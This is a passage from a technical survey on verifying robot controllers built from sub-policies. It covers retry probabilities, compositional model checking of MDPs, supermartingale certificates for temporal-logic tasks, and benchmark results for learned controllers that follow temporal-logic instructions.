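Suppose an attempt at a subtask succeeds with probability 0.90, returns the robot to the start with probability 0.08, and ends in a fatal failure, such as a fall, with probability 0.02. Without retries, the subtask contributes a factor of 0.90 to the success probability of a chain. If the controller tries again whenever the robot is back at the start, the probability x of eventual success satisfies x = 0.90 + 0.08x, so x = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. Two attempts already give 0.972, so a limit of two or three attempts barely lowers the probability of success. For three such subtasks in sequence, unlimited retries raise the success probability from 0.729 to 0.936.

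The same calculation works with bounds. Suppose that, from every entry state, an attempt succeeds with probability at least s and fails fatally with probability at most f, and that otherwise the robot returns to the entry set. Let v be the lowest probability of eventual success from any entry state. If an attempt from some state succeeds with probability a and fails fatally with probability b, the probability of eventual success from there is at least

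a + (1 − a − b)v = a(1 − v) + (1 − b)v ≥ s(1 − v) + (1 − f)v.

This holds for every entry state, so v itself is at least the right-hand side, which gives v ≥ s/(s + f). The bound on fatal failures, f, affects this guarantee most. In the example, halving f to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 0.989, while raising s from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it only to 0.979.

The state has to be complete, as in the composition theorem. If the 8% of runs that return do so because a door is locked all day, every retry fails too, and the probability of success stays at 0.90. Retries also drain the battery, which may take the robot outside the entry set.

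Retries can also change which sub-policy is best. A sub-policy that succeeds with probability 0.93 and otherwise always falls is better than the one above for a single attempt. With retries, however, the one above succeeds with probability 0.978, while the other stays at 0.93.

A reach-avoid certificate without a time limit already accounts for some retries. If the same sub-policy keeps running after the robot rolls back, and only the fatal states count as unsafe, a RASM directly gives a lower bound on the probability of eventual success. In the example, that bound could be at most 0.978, which corresponds to λ = 46 in the simple formula. The separate calculation is needed when an attempt has a deadline or a different sub-policy takes over after a failure. In the high-level model of Neary and co-workers, for example, a robot that runs out of time in a safe place counts as having failed.

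### Why one best policy per room is not enough

When a room has several useful exits, a single success probability no longer describes a sub-policy's behavior. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two exits. One policy leaves by the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7, while another leaves by the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2.

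Suppose the rest of the route succeeds with probability 0.8 from the first exit and 0.3 from the second. The first policy then completes the task with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the second with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the rest of the route instead succeeds with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, the first policy is better, with 0.53 against 0.26. The right choice of policy therefore depends on the rest of the route as well as the room. A designer who trains for the highest probability of leaving the room safely would choose the first policy (0.9 against 0.8), which is the worse choice in the first case.

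If only one exit is useful, every other outcome is worth zero, so the policy most likely to reach that exit is best whatever comes next. Methods that multiply one number per sub-policy rely on this. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) points out that Neary and co-workers treat reaching any other exit as equivalent to an error.

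### Composing rooms exactly

*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for finite MDPs with known probabilities, and it allows components to have any number of exits. It represents each component as an open MDP, an MDP with numbered entrances and exits. The components are connected in string diagrams, a graphical notation from category theory in which boxes stand for components and wires connect exits to entrances. Two components can be placed in sequence or side by side, and a wire from an exit back to an earlier entrance forms a loop.

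Once a policy is fixed, a table with one row per entrance and one column per exit describes a component. Each entry is the probability of leaving by that exit after entering by that entrance. When components run in sequence and none leads back to an earlier one, the table for the whole sequence is the matrix product of their tables. The sum 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 above is one entry of such a product.

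A loop adds a geometric series. Let D contain the probabilities of leaving without using the loop, A those of entering the loop from outside, B those of going round once more, and C those of leaving from the loop. The table of the whole is then

D + AC + ABC + AB²C + …

In the retry example, these are single numbers, with D = C = 0.90 and A = B = 0.08. The series is 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90/(1 − 0.08), which is again 0.978. In practice, a program solves a system of linear equations instead of adding up the terms. The series uses only sums and products of nonnegative numbers, so if each entry is a lower bound that holds from every state of its entrance, the result is also a lower bound. Certified bounds for trained sub-policies could therefore be used as the entries.

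If the policy has not been chosen yet, a component has one table for every memoryless policy. The method combines every table of one component with every table of the next and discards those that are no better than another table in any entry. The restriction to memoryless policies matters for loops, because a policy with memory could act differently on each pass through the loop, and then no single B would describe it.

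#### Speed on repeated components

Watanabe and co-workers implemented this in a tool called CompMDP, which computes the highest expected reward. This requires tables of both expected rewards and probabilities, because the reward from a later room counts only in runs that reach it. The method assumes that the complete model terminates with probability 1 under every policy. They compared CompMDP with PRISM, a standard program for checking probabilistic models, on a laptop with a time limit of 1,200 seconds.

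| Model | States | CompMDP | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets, four versions | 250,000 | 1 to 3 s | 56 to 65 s |
| Patrol | 100 million | 22 s | over 1,200 s |
| Wholesale | 50 million | 14 s | over 1,200 s |

The patrol model is built from tasks, rooms, floors and buildings, many of them identical copies. CompMDP analyses identical components once and reuses the result. Disguising the copies as different components raised the time on other patrol models from 21–30 seconds to 83–121 seconds, roughly in proportion to the number of distinct components. Reuse would therefore help much less in a building where every room differs.

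Dividing a model too finely can also slow down the analysis. The times for Packets and Wholesale come from runs in which CompMDP passed the lower layers to PRISM as single blocks. When it divided these models down to individual states, it exceeded the time limit on all of them. Watanabe and colleagues recommend stopping about halfway down the layers, because the best depth is not known in advance.

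### Pareto curves over exits

The exact method becomes impractical when a component has many useful policies. The 2024 work on Pareto curves therefore keeps only an approximation of the best trade-offs between exits. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as likely to reach every exit and more likely to reach one of them. On a plot where each axis is the probability of reaching one exit, the Pareto-optimal policies and random mixtures of them form a curve.

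The algorithm encloses the curve between an inner and an outer boundary:

1. It chooses a weight for each exit, such as 0.8 and 0.3, and finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of exit probabilities. This is an ordinary optimisation problem for one MDP.
2. The policy's exit probabilities give a point that is certainly achievable, which extends the inner boundary. Its weighted sum is a maximum that no policy can exceed, which cuts down the outer boundary.
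3. It repeats this with other weights until the boundaries are within a chosen tolerance of each other.
4. It replaces the component by a tiny MDP whose only actions are the corner points of a boundary, connects these tiny MDPs as in the original diagram, and computes the curve of the whole.

Using the inner boundaries in step 4 gives a lower bound on the best success probability, and using the outer ones gives an upper bound. The program can also recover a policy that achieves the lower bound.

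#### How errors spread through a chain and a loop

Small tolerances for the components can still produce a large gap for the whole. In one example from the paper, the first component reaches its first exit with probability between 0.3 and 0.4 and its second with probability between 0.2 and 0.3. The second component succeeds with probability between 0.70 and 0.75 from the first exit and between 0.60 and 0.65 from the second. The composition therefore succeeds with probability between 0.33 and 0.495, a gap of 0.165, compared with 0.1 for the first component and 0.05 for the second. If there are no loops, the gap, apart from errors made in step 4, is at most the first component's gap times its number of exits, plus the second component's gap.

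There is no such limit with loops. Suppose an attempt returns to the start with probability 0.99 and succeeds with a probability known to lie between 0.001 and 0.009. With unlimited retries, the probability of eventual success lies between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so a gap of 0.008 grows to 0.8. When almost every attempt ends back at the start, the result depends on the ratio of two small probabilities, and an engineer has to know both very accurately. Errors can also have no effect on the result, for example if the best policy never enters the poorly analysed room.

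#### Speed and accuracy

The experiments compared the method with using the program Storm to analyse the whole model at once. The limits were 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. The grids have 100 or 250 rooms along each side. In the dice rooms, a player chooses among biased dice, and the score determines the exit.

| Model | States | Whole model | Pareto, tolerance 0.01: time and final gap | Pareto, tolerance 0.0001: time and final gap |
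|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way grid, 100 × 100 large rooms | 110 million | out of memory | 17 s, 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 32 s, 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| One-way grid, 100 × 100 dice rooms | 54 million | 170 s | 5 s, 0.3 | 7 s, 0.0002 |
| One-way grid, 250 × 250 dice rooms | 330 million | out of memory | 46 s, 1 | 88 s, 0.0007 |
| Loop of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 11 s, 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸ | 22 s, 7 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Two-way grid, 100 × 100 small rooms | 0.85 million | 19 s | over 15 min | over 15 min |

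With a tolerance of 0.01, the final gap on the largest dice grid was 1, so the analysis gave no information. The stricter tolerance fixed this and only doubled the time. In the two-way grid, the robot can go back through any door, so rooms have up to four exits. The method failed on one such model, which Storm solved in 19 seconds without splitting it up. Watanabe and colleagues say that the method has difficulty with components that have more than three exits. Ordinary buildings have two-way doors, so this limitation affects the robots discussed here.

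The extremely small gaps are less impressive than they look. The program stores numbers with about 16 significant digits, so two bounds can differ by 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸ only if both are below about 10⁻⁵¹. The robot in the loop of 2,000 rooms therefore almost certainly falls into a hole before reaching the end, and the gap should be compared with its tiny probability of success.

The algorithm in the paper on Pareto caching saves work by starting from the end of the route. It first estimates the value of each exit, then optimises the room using only those values as weights, without computing the rest of the Pareto curve. If the same kind of room appears again with weights of 0.75 and 0.3, the stored results for 0.8 and 0.3 may already give close enough bounds. Any result the algorithm returns is within the required precision, but Watanabe and colleagues have not proved that it always finishes.

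This suggests that a designer who knows the approximate value of each exit can train a sub-policy using that value as the reward for leaving through that exit. The values change as other sub-policies improve, so the designer may have to retrain some sub-policies.

### Hierarchical models with one preferred exit

*Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) avoids sets of policies by assuming that the best policy for each subtask on its own is also part of a best policy for the whole. This holds if the subtask has a single exit or leaves no choices to make. The paper also covers subtasks with a success exit and a failure exit when success is always preferable. Watanabe and colleagues object that the assumption practically forces each component to have one exit, and that it fails in their patrol and wholesale models.

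Junges and Spaan's method can handle many subtasks that are similar but not identical. It replaces each subtask with a single step in a much smaller MDP and uses an interval to bound the subtask's exact result. It analyses groups of subtasks together and splits a group only when its interval is too wide.

Their introductory example sends a token over an unreliable channel. The sender repeats a message until it gets through, and the receiver does the same with the confirmation. If each transmission succeeds with probability p, this takes 2/p steps on average. p varies with the quality of the channel, from 0.32 to about 0.78, so passing one token takes between 2.56 and 6.25 steps on average. For three tokens, the average total is between 7.68 and 18.75 steps. Splitting the values of p into a low and a high group narrows this range to between 10.12 and 14.25, and the exact average is about 12.3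 steps.

The experiments used models of networks, job schedulers and robots with 10 million to about a billion states, on a laptop limited to 8 gigabytes of memory. The baseline analyses every subtask separately. The last three columns show how long the lower bound took to reach the stated fraction of the upper bound.

| Benchmark | Every subtask separately | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
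| "corr", third version | 689 s | 51 s | 313 s | 568 s |
| "mail", larger version | 738 s | 16 s | 43 s | 130 s |
| "netw", smallest version | 23 s | 8 s | 33 s | 46 s |

The intervals save the most work when a rough answer is enough. For a requirement such as "at least 0.95", an engineer can stop as soon as the lower bound reaches 0.95 or the upper bound falls below it.

### Why products fail for endless tasks

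If a robot that patrols a building completes each round with probability 0.99, it completes 100 rounds with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and 500 rounds with probability below 0.01. The probability that it patrols forever is zero. To complete 100 rounds with probability 0.95, it could fail only about one round in 1,950.

If 0.99 is only a lower bound, the product still tends to zero but gives no information about the true probability, and the patrol may never fail. Loose bounds are therefore much more harmful in long tasks than in short ones. In the corridor described earlier, the robot gets from position 5 to the target at 0 with probability 1 − 1/1025, but the certificate V(x) = 2^(x−5) proves a lower bound of only 1 − 1/32. If something carries the robot back to 5 after each success, it completes 100 rounds with probability 0.907, while the certified bound is 0.042.

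#### What a positive bound requires

The bound for an endless task can be positive if the rounds become safer. Let qᵢ be an upper bound, below 1, on the probability of failure in round i. The product of all the factors 1 − qᵢ is positive exactly when the qᵢ have a finite sum, and it is at least 1 minus that sum. If q₁ is 0.01 and each later bound is half the one before, the sum is 0.02 and the patrol lasts forever with probability at least 0.98. If qᵢ = 0.01/i, the bounds approach zero but their sum is infinite, so the product tends to zero, though it is still about 0.87 after a million rounds. A fixed controller on an unchanging machine rarely satisfies the condition, because its certificate gives the same bound for every round.

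The usual alternative is a region that the robot never leaves. If the noise is bounded and the controller can correct the largest possible disturbance, every round inside the region is certain to succeed. The racing car of Ivanov and co-workers is an example without noise. If the robot reaches the region with probability at least p, it therefore satisfies the whole unending task with probability at least p. When the route to the region consists of several subtasks, the composition theorem gives p.

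In a task that never ends, the probability of fatal failure matters far more than the success rate, because the robot can try again after any other failure. Suppose each attempt at a round succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns the robot to the start. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99^n, which tends to zero, so the robot completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1. But a patrol that succeeds with probability 0.90 and has a 2% chance of a fatal fall at each attempt will eventually end.

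### Checking endless tasks room by room

A yes-or-no version of the question can be answered compositionally for finite models with loops. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for deciding whether some policy visits a marked set of states infinitely often with probability 1. In the patrol, the marked states could be those in which the robot completes a round.

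The answer to this question depends only on which probabilities are zero. From each entrance of a room, the algorithm considers policies that never reach a dead end, meaning a state from which neither an exit nor a marked state is reachable. For each such policy, it records which exits the robot might take and whether the robot might pass a marked state on the way. These two facts are enough to decide the question for the whole building.

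For rooms in sequence, the algorithm combines the records for every exit the robot might take. It also rejects any combination in which the only way out of a part of the building leads back to that part's entrance without passing through a marked state, because the robot can then circle forever without completing a round.

The number of possible sets of exits can grow exponentially with the number of exits. A second algorithm avoids listing them all and runs in polynomial time. It starts with a policy that keeps as many entrances as possible in use, removes the entrances from which the robot can't avoid losing, and repeats until nothing changes. However, the answer becomes "no" if no policy can avoid a one-in-a-million risk of fatal failure, even though the robot might patrol for years before failing.

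### Streett supermartingales

For systems with infinitely many states, a task that never ends needs a certificate that is a function on states, like a RASM. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced such a certificate for all omega-regular specifications, the properties of infinite runs that finite automata can express. They include every LTL formula.

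The certificate applies to the product of the system and an automaton that expresses the specification through pairs of sets (A, B), called Streett pairs. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For example, A could contain the states in which someone requests a delivery and B those in which the robot delivers something. The robot must then keep making deliveries if requests keep coming. When A contains every state outside B, the pair requires infinitely many visits to B, which is the Büchi condition of the patrol.

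*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) restates the definition in a single inequality. A Streett supermartingale is a function r with values of at least 0 and two positive constants ε and M, such that at every state x:

- if x is in B, the expected value of r after one step is at most r(x) + M;
- if x is in A but not in B, it is at most r(x) − ε;
- at all other states, it is at most r(x).

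If such a function exists, the run satisfies the pair with probability 1 from every starting state. Abate and co-workers derive this from a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund, but a counting argument also works. Before visit number k + 1 to B, the run visits B at most k times, and those visits raise r by at most kM in expectation. Each visit to A outside B lowers r by at least ε in expectation, and r can't fall below 0. The expected number of visits to A outside B during this period is therefore at most (r(x₀) + kM)/ε, which is finite. So, with probability 1, a run that visits B at most k times visits A only finitely often. This holds for every k, which proves the claim.

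Suppose the wall at position 10 of the corridor is now harmless, so that a robot bumping into it stays where it is, and the robot goes back to position 5 after each visit to the target at 0. Let B contain only position 0, let A contain all the others, and let r(x) = x. The expected value of r falls by at least 0.6 per step outside B and rises by 5 in B. Therefore r is a Streett supermartingale with ε = 0.6 and M = 5, and the robot returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 1. If the wall is fatal, no certificate exists, because the robot stays at 10 after a crash and r would have to keep falling there without going below 0.

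A specification with several pairs needs one function for each pair. Two Büchi conditions can express the task of the robot that must keep returning to two offices. One function falls until the robot reaches the first office, and the other falls until it reaches the second. The automaton's state tracks other requirements, such as avoiding the conference room while it is busy, so r can depend on that state as well as on the robot's position.

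Abate and colleagues search for the control policy and the certificate together, writing both as polynomials with unknown coefficients. The method requires that the expected value of a polynomial after one step is again a polynomial, and it then finds a solution whenever one of the chosen form exists. They tested a prototype on several verification and control problems with infinitely many states.

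### Bounds below probability one

A certificate for probability 1 does not apply on its own if the robot has a small chance of falling on its way to a safe region, but we can combine it with a certificate for staying in a region. If a stochastic barrier function shows that the run stays in a region forever with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, and the Streett conditions hold inside that region, the counting argument still works as long as the count stops when a run leaves the region. Almost every run that stays inside then satisfies the specification, so the specification holds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

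Two papers from 2025 develop certificates for probabilities below 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* shows how to extend any certificate for probability 1 to lower probabilities, as long as removing a finite initial part of a run never changes whether it satisfies the specification. Streett pairs have this property because they concern only what happens infinitely often. The method computes both upper and lower bounds. If a proof attempt fails, an upper bound can show that the policy in question cannot achieve the required probability.

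*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton has two parts. The second contains all the accepting states, and there the current state and input determine the next state. Choices can occur only before a run enters the second part, and a controller can make them when it chooses its actions. For "eventually always upright", for example, the choice can be when to enter the second part, after which the run is accepted only if the pendulum never falls. The certificate is a function on the product of the system and this automaton.

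The two papers appeared within about a month of each other, and each describes its certificate as the first quantitative one for omega-regular specifications. Both methods search automatically for certificates built from polynomials, and both papers report solving infinite-state problems that earlier tools or certificates could not. Henzinger and colleagues require the system and the controller to be expressible with polynomial inequalities, which excludes most neural networks.

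### Neural policies and separate proofs

None of these methods trains a neural policy. The work on string diagrams, Pareto curves and hierarchical models is compositional, but it assumes finite MDPs with known probabilities. The supermartingale methods allow infinitely many states, but each searches for a certificate that covers the whole product of system and automaton.

The Streett conditions don't require polynomials, however. They compare the value at one state with the expected value one step later, and the verifier for a neural RASM checks the same kind of comparison on its grid. A learner could therefore train a network for r in the same way, but it would face the same difficulty in high dimensions.

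Separate certificates can also be combined for a patrol. Suppose a round consists of k subtasks, each with a nonnegative function Vᵢ that is at most 1 on its entry set and falls by at least ε in expectation both there and at every other state the robot can reach before the exit. While subtask i is running, let r be Vᵢ plus 2 for each subtask still to come in the round. When the controller switches within a round, the new function starts at no more than 1 and the added constant falls by 2, so r still decreases. At the end of a round r rises by a bounded amount, which the conditions allow if B contains the states in which a round ends. This makes r a Streett supermartingale for the whole patrol, without a search for a new function.

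The construction works only if the robot can't reach a fatal state during any subtask. The nine-room sub-policies, with certified bounds between 57.7% and 75.1%, are far from meeting that condition.

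## Controllers that follow temporal instructions without a certificate

Researchers who don't require a certificate have already trained controllers that patrol, complete chains of twelve subgoals and operate robot arms from camera images. Their results suggest what a designer gives up by requiring one.

### One policy for many formulas

DiRL and CLAPS train sub-policies for one given formula. A formula-conditioned policy is a single network that takes an encoding of the formula as an extra input. After training on many tasks, it should carry out new formulas without further training.

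An early example, LTL2Action (Vaezipoor and co-workers, 2021), encodes the formula's syntax tree with a graph neural network and rewrites the formula during the run. Once the robot has reached A, for example, "A, then B" becomes "eventually B". Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues object in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) that the network has to learn the meaning of the temporal operators from experience. The method also can't handle tasks that never end.

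Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, use an automaton instead of the syntax tree, so the policy never has to interpret an operator:

1. The program translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and lists the paths from the current automaton state to a cycle through an accepting state.
2. It turns each path into a sequence of reach-avoid steps. Each step lists the labels that move the automaton along the path and those that would move it elsewhere.
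3. A value network estimates how well the policy would do on each sequence from the present state, and the program picks the sequence with the highest estimate.
4. The policy acts with this sequence as input until the automaton changes state, and the program then chooses again.

Training uses random reach-avoid sequences, which become longer as the policy improves. The policy receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching a forbidden label.

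The tests covered 16 formulas in three simulated environments: a grid of letters, a plane with overlapping regions, and ZoneEnv, in which a robot with lidar drives among coloured zones. Jackermeier and Abate trained the policy five times in each environment and ran 500 episodes per training run. DeepLTL's average success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.07 to 1.00 for LTL2Action. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL reached 0.90 to 0.98, while GCRL-LTL, which composes single-goal policies by graph search, reached 0.85 to 0.89 and took more steps.

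Jackermeier and Abate also prove that, if discounting applies only to visits to accepting states, the policy with the highest expected reward has an average success probability within 2·log(1/γ)·O of the best possible. O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, under any policy, in runs that fail. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the gap is at most about 0.10. But the bound holds only on average over formulas and only for an optimal policy, which training may not find. The experiments also discount every time step to favour fast solutions, so the theorem doesn't apply to the policies they tested, for which only measured success rates are available.

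### Looking ahead or taking one subgoal at a time

DeepLTL gives the policy the whole sequence because the best way to reach A may depend on what comes next. Jackermeier and colleagues give the example of a room that locks when the robot enters. If the robot reaches A inside that room, it can no longer reach B. Their newer method keeps the sequence but describes each step with a short Boolean formula instead of a list of label sets. For instance, the four sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} become "a and not c". A policy that has learned to achieve a and b separately can then more easily achieve both together.

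By contrast, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) present a method in *One Subgoal at a Time*, called GenZ-LTL, that gives the policy only the current reach-avoid step. The policy therefore never receives a sequence longer than those in its training. GenZ-LTL also simplifies the observation. A ZoneEnv robot has separate lidar readings for each colour, but a given step depends only on the distance to the target colour and the distance to the nearest forbidden one. "Reach green, avoid blue" and "reach yellow, avoid red" are therefore the same task for the policy.

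A second network estimates the worst future safety violation, and training penalises the policy in states where that estimate is positive. If the robot doesn't reach a subgoal within a time limit, it tries an alternative.

Each row of the table gives average success rates over four formulas, with five training runs and 100 episodes each. RAD-embeddings is another method that conditions the policy on an automaton.

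| Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, simpler | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Letter grid, harder | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| ZoneEnv, simpler | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ZoneEnv, harder | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

GenZ-LTL also kept a high success rate on chains of up to 12 subgoals. These results favour the simpler policy in environments where no early choice rules out a later one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that taking subgoals one at a time can miss a solution that exists.

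The simpler letter-grid formulas come from the DeepLTL paper, in which Jackermeier and Abate reported success rates of at least 0.97 for every formula on the grid. Guo and colleagues measured DeepLTL at between 0.81 and 0.91 on the simpler formulas, possibly because they ran a deterministic version of each policy, whereas DeepLTL samples its actions. Measured rates for the same method can evidently differ by ten points or more between two groups.

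Guo and colleagues tested tasks that never end by running episodes ten times as long as those in training. On one ZoneEnv task, GenZ-LTL's runs reached accepting states about 55 times on average, and 7% of them touched a forbidden zone, compared with 39% of DeepLTL's runs. If the risk per visit stayed constant, only about a quarter of GenZ-LTL's runs would reach accepting states 1,000 times without touching a forbidden zone.

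### Recombining stored skills

Another way to handle new formulas is to store a value function for each goal and combine these functions when a formula arrives. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman did this with skill machines in 2022. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, cite them for the rule that the value of "A or B" is the larger of the two stored values and the value of "A and B" is the smaller.

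If each stored value is the highest probability of reaching a goal, only the rule for "or" gives a lower bound. A robot that can reach A with probability 0.9 can reach "A or B" with at least that probability. But if regions A and B don't overlap, the robot can never be in both, even if it can reach each with probability 0.9. The smaller of the two values is therefore only an upper bound on the probability of reaching "A and B". A designer who wanted a guarantee would have to certify each conjunction separately.

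Manganaris and colleagues also point out that such methods usually need a separate skill for every automaton edge or a separate policy for every safety constraint. This becomes impractical when the constraints change during the task.

### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

Their own method, ACQL, trains for one formula at a time and takes both the goals and the safety constraints from the automaton. Some automaton states are dead ends, from which no path leads to an accepting state. In every other state, the safety condition is to avoid the labels that lead to a dead end, and the remaining outgoing edges give the subgoals. For the task "reach g₁ or g₂ without entering u, then reach g₃", the safety condition in the first stage is to stay out of u, and the subgoals are g₁ and g₂. In the second stage, the only subgoal is g₃ and entering u is allowed.

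One network estimates the future reward of each action, and another estimates the smallest safety margin over the rest of the run. The policy takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive estimated margin. If no action has a positive estimated margin, it takes the one with the largest. To learn from failed runs, the algorithm uses hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a run ended as its goal. Without this technique, average success on the tasks that end fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

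Manganaris and colleagues tested three simulated robots on five tasks. For each task, they did five training runs of 5 million steps, with 16 episodes of 1,000 steps per run. Each cell gives the success rates in percent for ACQL and for the Logical Options Framework, which trains a policy for each subgoal and penalizes unsafe steps.

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
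| Two goals in order | 83.8 / 98.8 | 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 91.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8 / 100 | 92.5 / 92.5 | 98.8 / 76.2 |
| One goal, unsafe region | 100 / 0 | 95.0 / 15.0 | 85.0 / 8.8 |
| Two goals, region unsafe until the first | 60.0 / 0 | 97.5 / 0 | 87.5 / 0 |
| Endless loop, unsafe region | 62.5 / 0 | 82.5 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 |

The other baseline, a reward machine with shaped rewards, reached 61.3% on one task and less than 4% on all the others. ACQL's advantage is mostly in safety, since the Logical Options Framework does about as well on several tasks that have no unsafe region. For the endless loop, a run counted as a success if it completed one round safely within the 1,000 steps.

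An average over training runs may not describe any single controller. The point mass's average success rate of 60.0% has a standard deviation of 54.8, the value you would get if three of the five controllers always succeeded and two always failed.

ACQL also learned to move a robot arm to three subgoals in a cabinet without touching the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. If the runs were independent, this shows a success probability of at least 0.83 at 95% confidence. Manganaris and colleagues then ran the policy on a real arm.

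ACQL's two value functions provably converge to their optimal values if there are finitely many states and actions, the step sizes are suitable, and the safety discount factor approaches 1. The experiments don't meet these assumptions because they use neural networks and continuous states, and cap the safety discount factor at 0.98.

The optimum may also be unsafe if the system is noisy, because the constraint applies to the expected value of the smallest margin in a run. Suppose this margin is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is 0.2, which satisfies the constraint, yet 40% of runs are unsafe.

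### Timed subgoals

Signal temporal logic adds time limits. An instruction such as "reach A and reach B, each within 160 steps" leaves the order and exact times open, which makes it hard to reward partial progress. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) removes this freedom by choosing a schedule, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120. The task then becomes a sequence of timed subgoals, plus constraints that must hold over fixed intervals. A single policy receives the schedule as an input and earns rewards for approaching the current subgoal and for completing it, with a penalty for touching an unsafe region.

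A value network estimates how well the policy would do with each schedule, and a random search uses these estimates to find promising schedules. The estimates are poor early in training, so relying on them alone gave a success rate of 54% on the simplest system, compared with 80% for random schedules. Combining schedules from the search, random schedules and the best schedules found so far gave 89%. Removing the distance reward had the largest effect, lowering the rate from 89% to 50%.

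Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on ten formulas for each of five simulated systems, with seven training runs and 512 starting states. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases on a point with two state variables, 86.5% on a quadrotor with 12, and 61.6% on a walking robot with 29. The best baseline reached 84.1% on the point, but most baselines stayed below 10% on the quadrotor and the walking robot. The comparison favoured the baselines, because they kept the best of ten attempts from each starting state, while TGPO had only one attempt.

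Meng and colleagues do not claim to guarantee an optimal policy, and they exclude formulas with "or" and tasks that repeat forever. Their systems have no noise, so if the policy is also deterministic and fails from even one starting state, the lower bound on the probability of success that holds for every starting state is 0.

### Adding the formula at run time

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks on the same recorded demonstrations, using no formulas in training. The first is a diffusion policy, which generates short action sequences by gradually removing noise from random numbers and can propose several different behaviours in the same situation. The second takes a proposed sequence and predicts which propositions will hold when the labels next change. It can therefore predict that a movement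 will lead to "light on" well before the robot touches the switch.

At run time, an automaton tracks progress through the formula. An automaton state d steps from acceptance has value γ^d, and a dead end has value 0. The controller scores each proposal by the expected value of the next automaton state and carries out the best one.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the task is "blue, then green". The start has a value of 0.81, and the state after blue has a value of 0.9. A proposal that leads to blue with probability 0.8, and otherwise makes no progress, scores 0.882, while one that leads to blue with probability 0.1 scores 0.819.

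The predictor gives a separate probability for each proposition, and the controller multiplies them as if they were independent. If the next region is equally likely to be either blue or green, the controller assigns a 25% chance to being in both. Zoellner and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead the controller when the automaton depends on combinations of propositions.

#### Results in simulation and on a real arm

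In the navigation tests, each of the 10,000 demonstrations showed a robot going to a single coloured region. The controller still succeeded in all 50 runs on each of three long formulas. One formula required eight visits in order, and another repeats forever, so Zoellner and colleagues tested it for two rounds. DOPPLER, a diffusion method that trains with the formula as an input, succeeded in 18%, 12% and 60% of runs on the three formulas. Two methods guided by a numerical score for how well a run satisfies the formula never succeeded. One of them, STL-GPC, used the same diffusion policy as the controller, so the gap between the two comes from how the controller ranks proposals.

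CALVIN is a simulated table with a robot arm, a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. After training on six hours of human play, the controller averaged a 94.3% success rate on six composite instructions, again with 50 runs each. Two baselines planned sequences of states in which, for example, the light always went off, but their actions rarely turned it off. The diffusion policy used camera images, but the predictor received the simulator's exact state.

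An optional step adjusts the chosen actions to satisfy a safety constraint that the user adds at run time. On three tasks with such a constraint, this step raised the rate at which the robot satisfied both the task and the constraint from 42% to 98%, from 0% to 82%, and from 0% to 98%.

A real robot arm learned from 130 demonstrations to pick up a box and pour from it into either of two bowls. It ran 20 trials for each of four instructions and five for alternating between the bowls. It completed three full cycles in all five alternating trials. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on the success probability is only 0.55 for five successes in five trials, compared with 0.94 for 50 in 50.

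Zoellner and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the formula will be satisfied, because the controller looks only one label change ahead. If the labels are correct, the automaton tracks the formula without error. It can show that a finite task is complete, but it gives no lower bound on the probability that the robot will complete the task.

### Comparison with the certified experiments

| Experiment | Input to the controller | Task | Result |
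|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues, nine rooms | 2 state variables | 3 subtasks | 33%, proven |
| Badings and colleagues | 2 to 4 state variables | 1 reach-avoid task | up to 99.9999%, proven |
| Ivanov and colleagues, racing car | 21 laser readings | any number of track segments | certain without noise, proven |
| Guo and colleagues, harder ZoneEnv formulas | lidar | several subgoals | 98%, measured |
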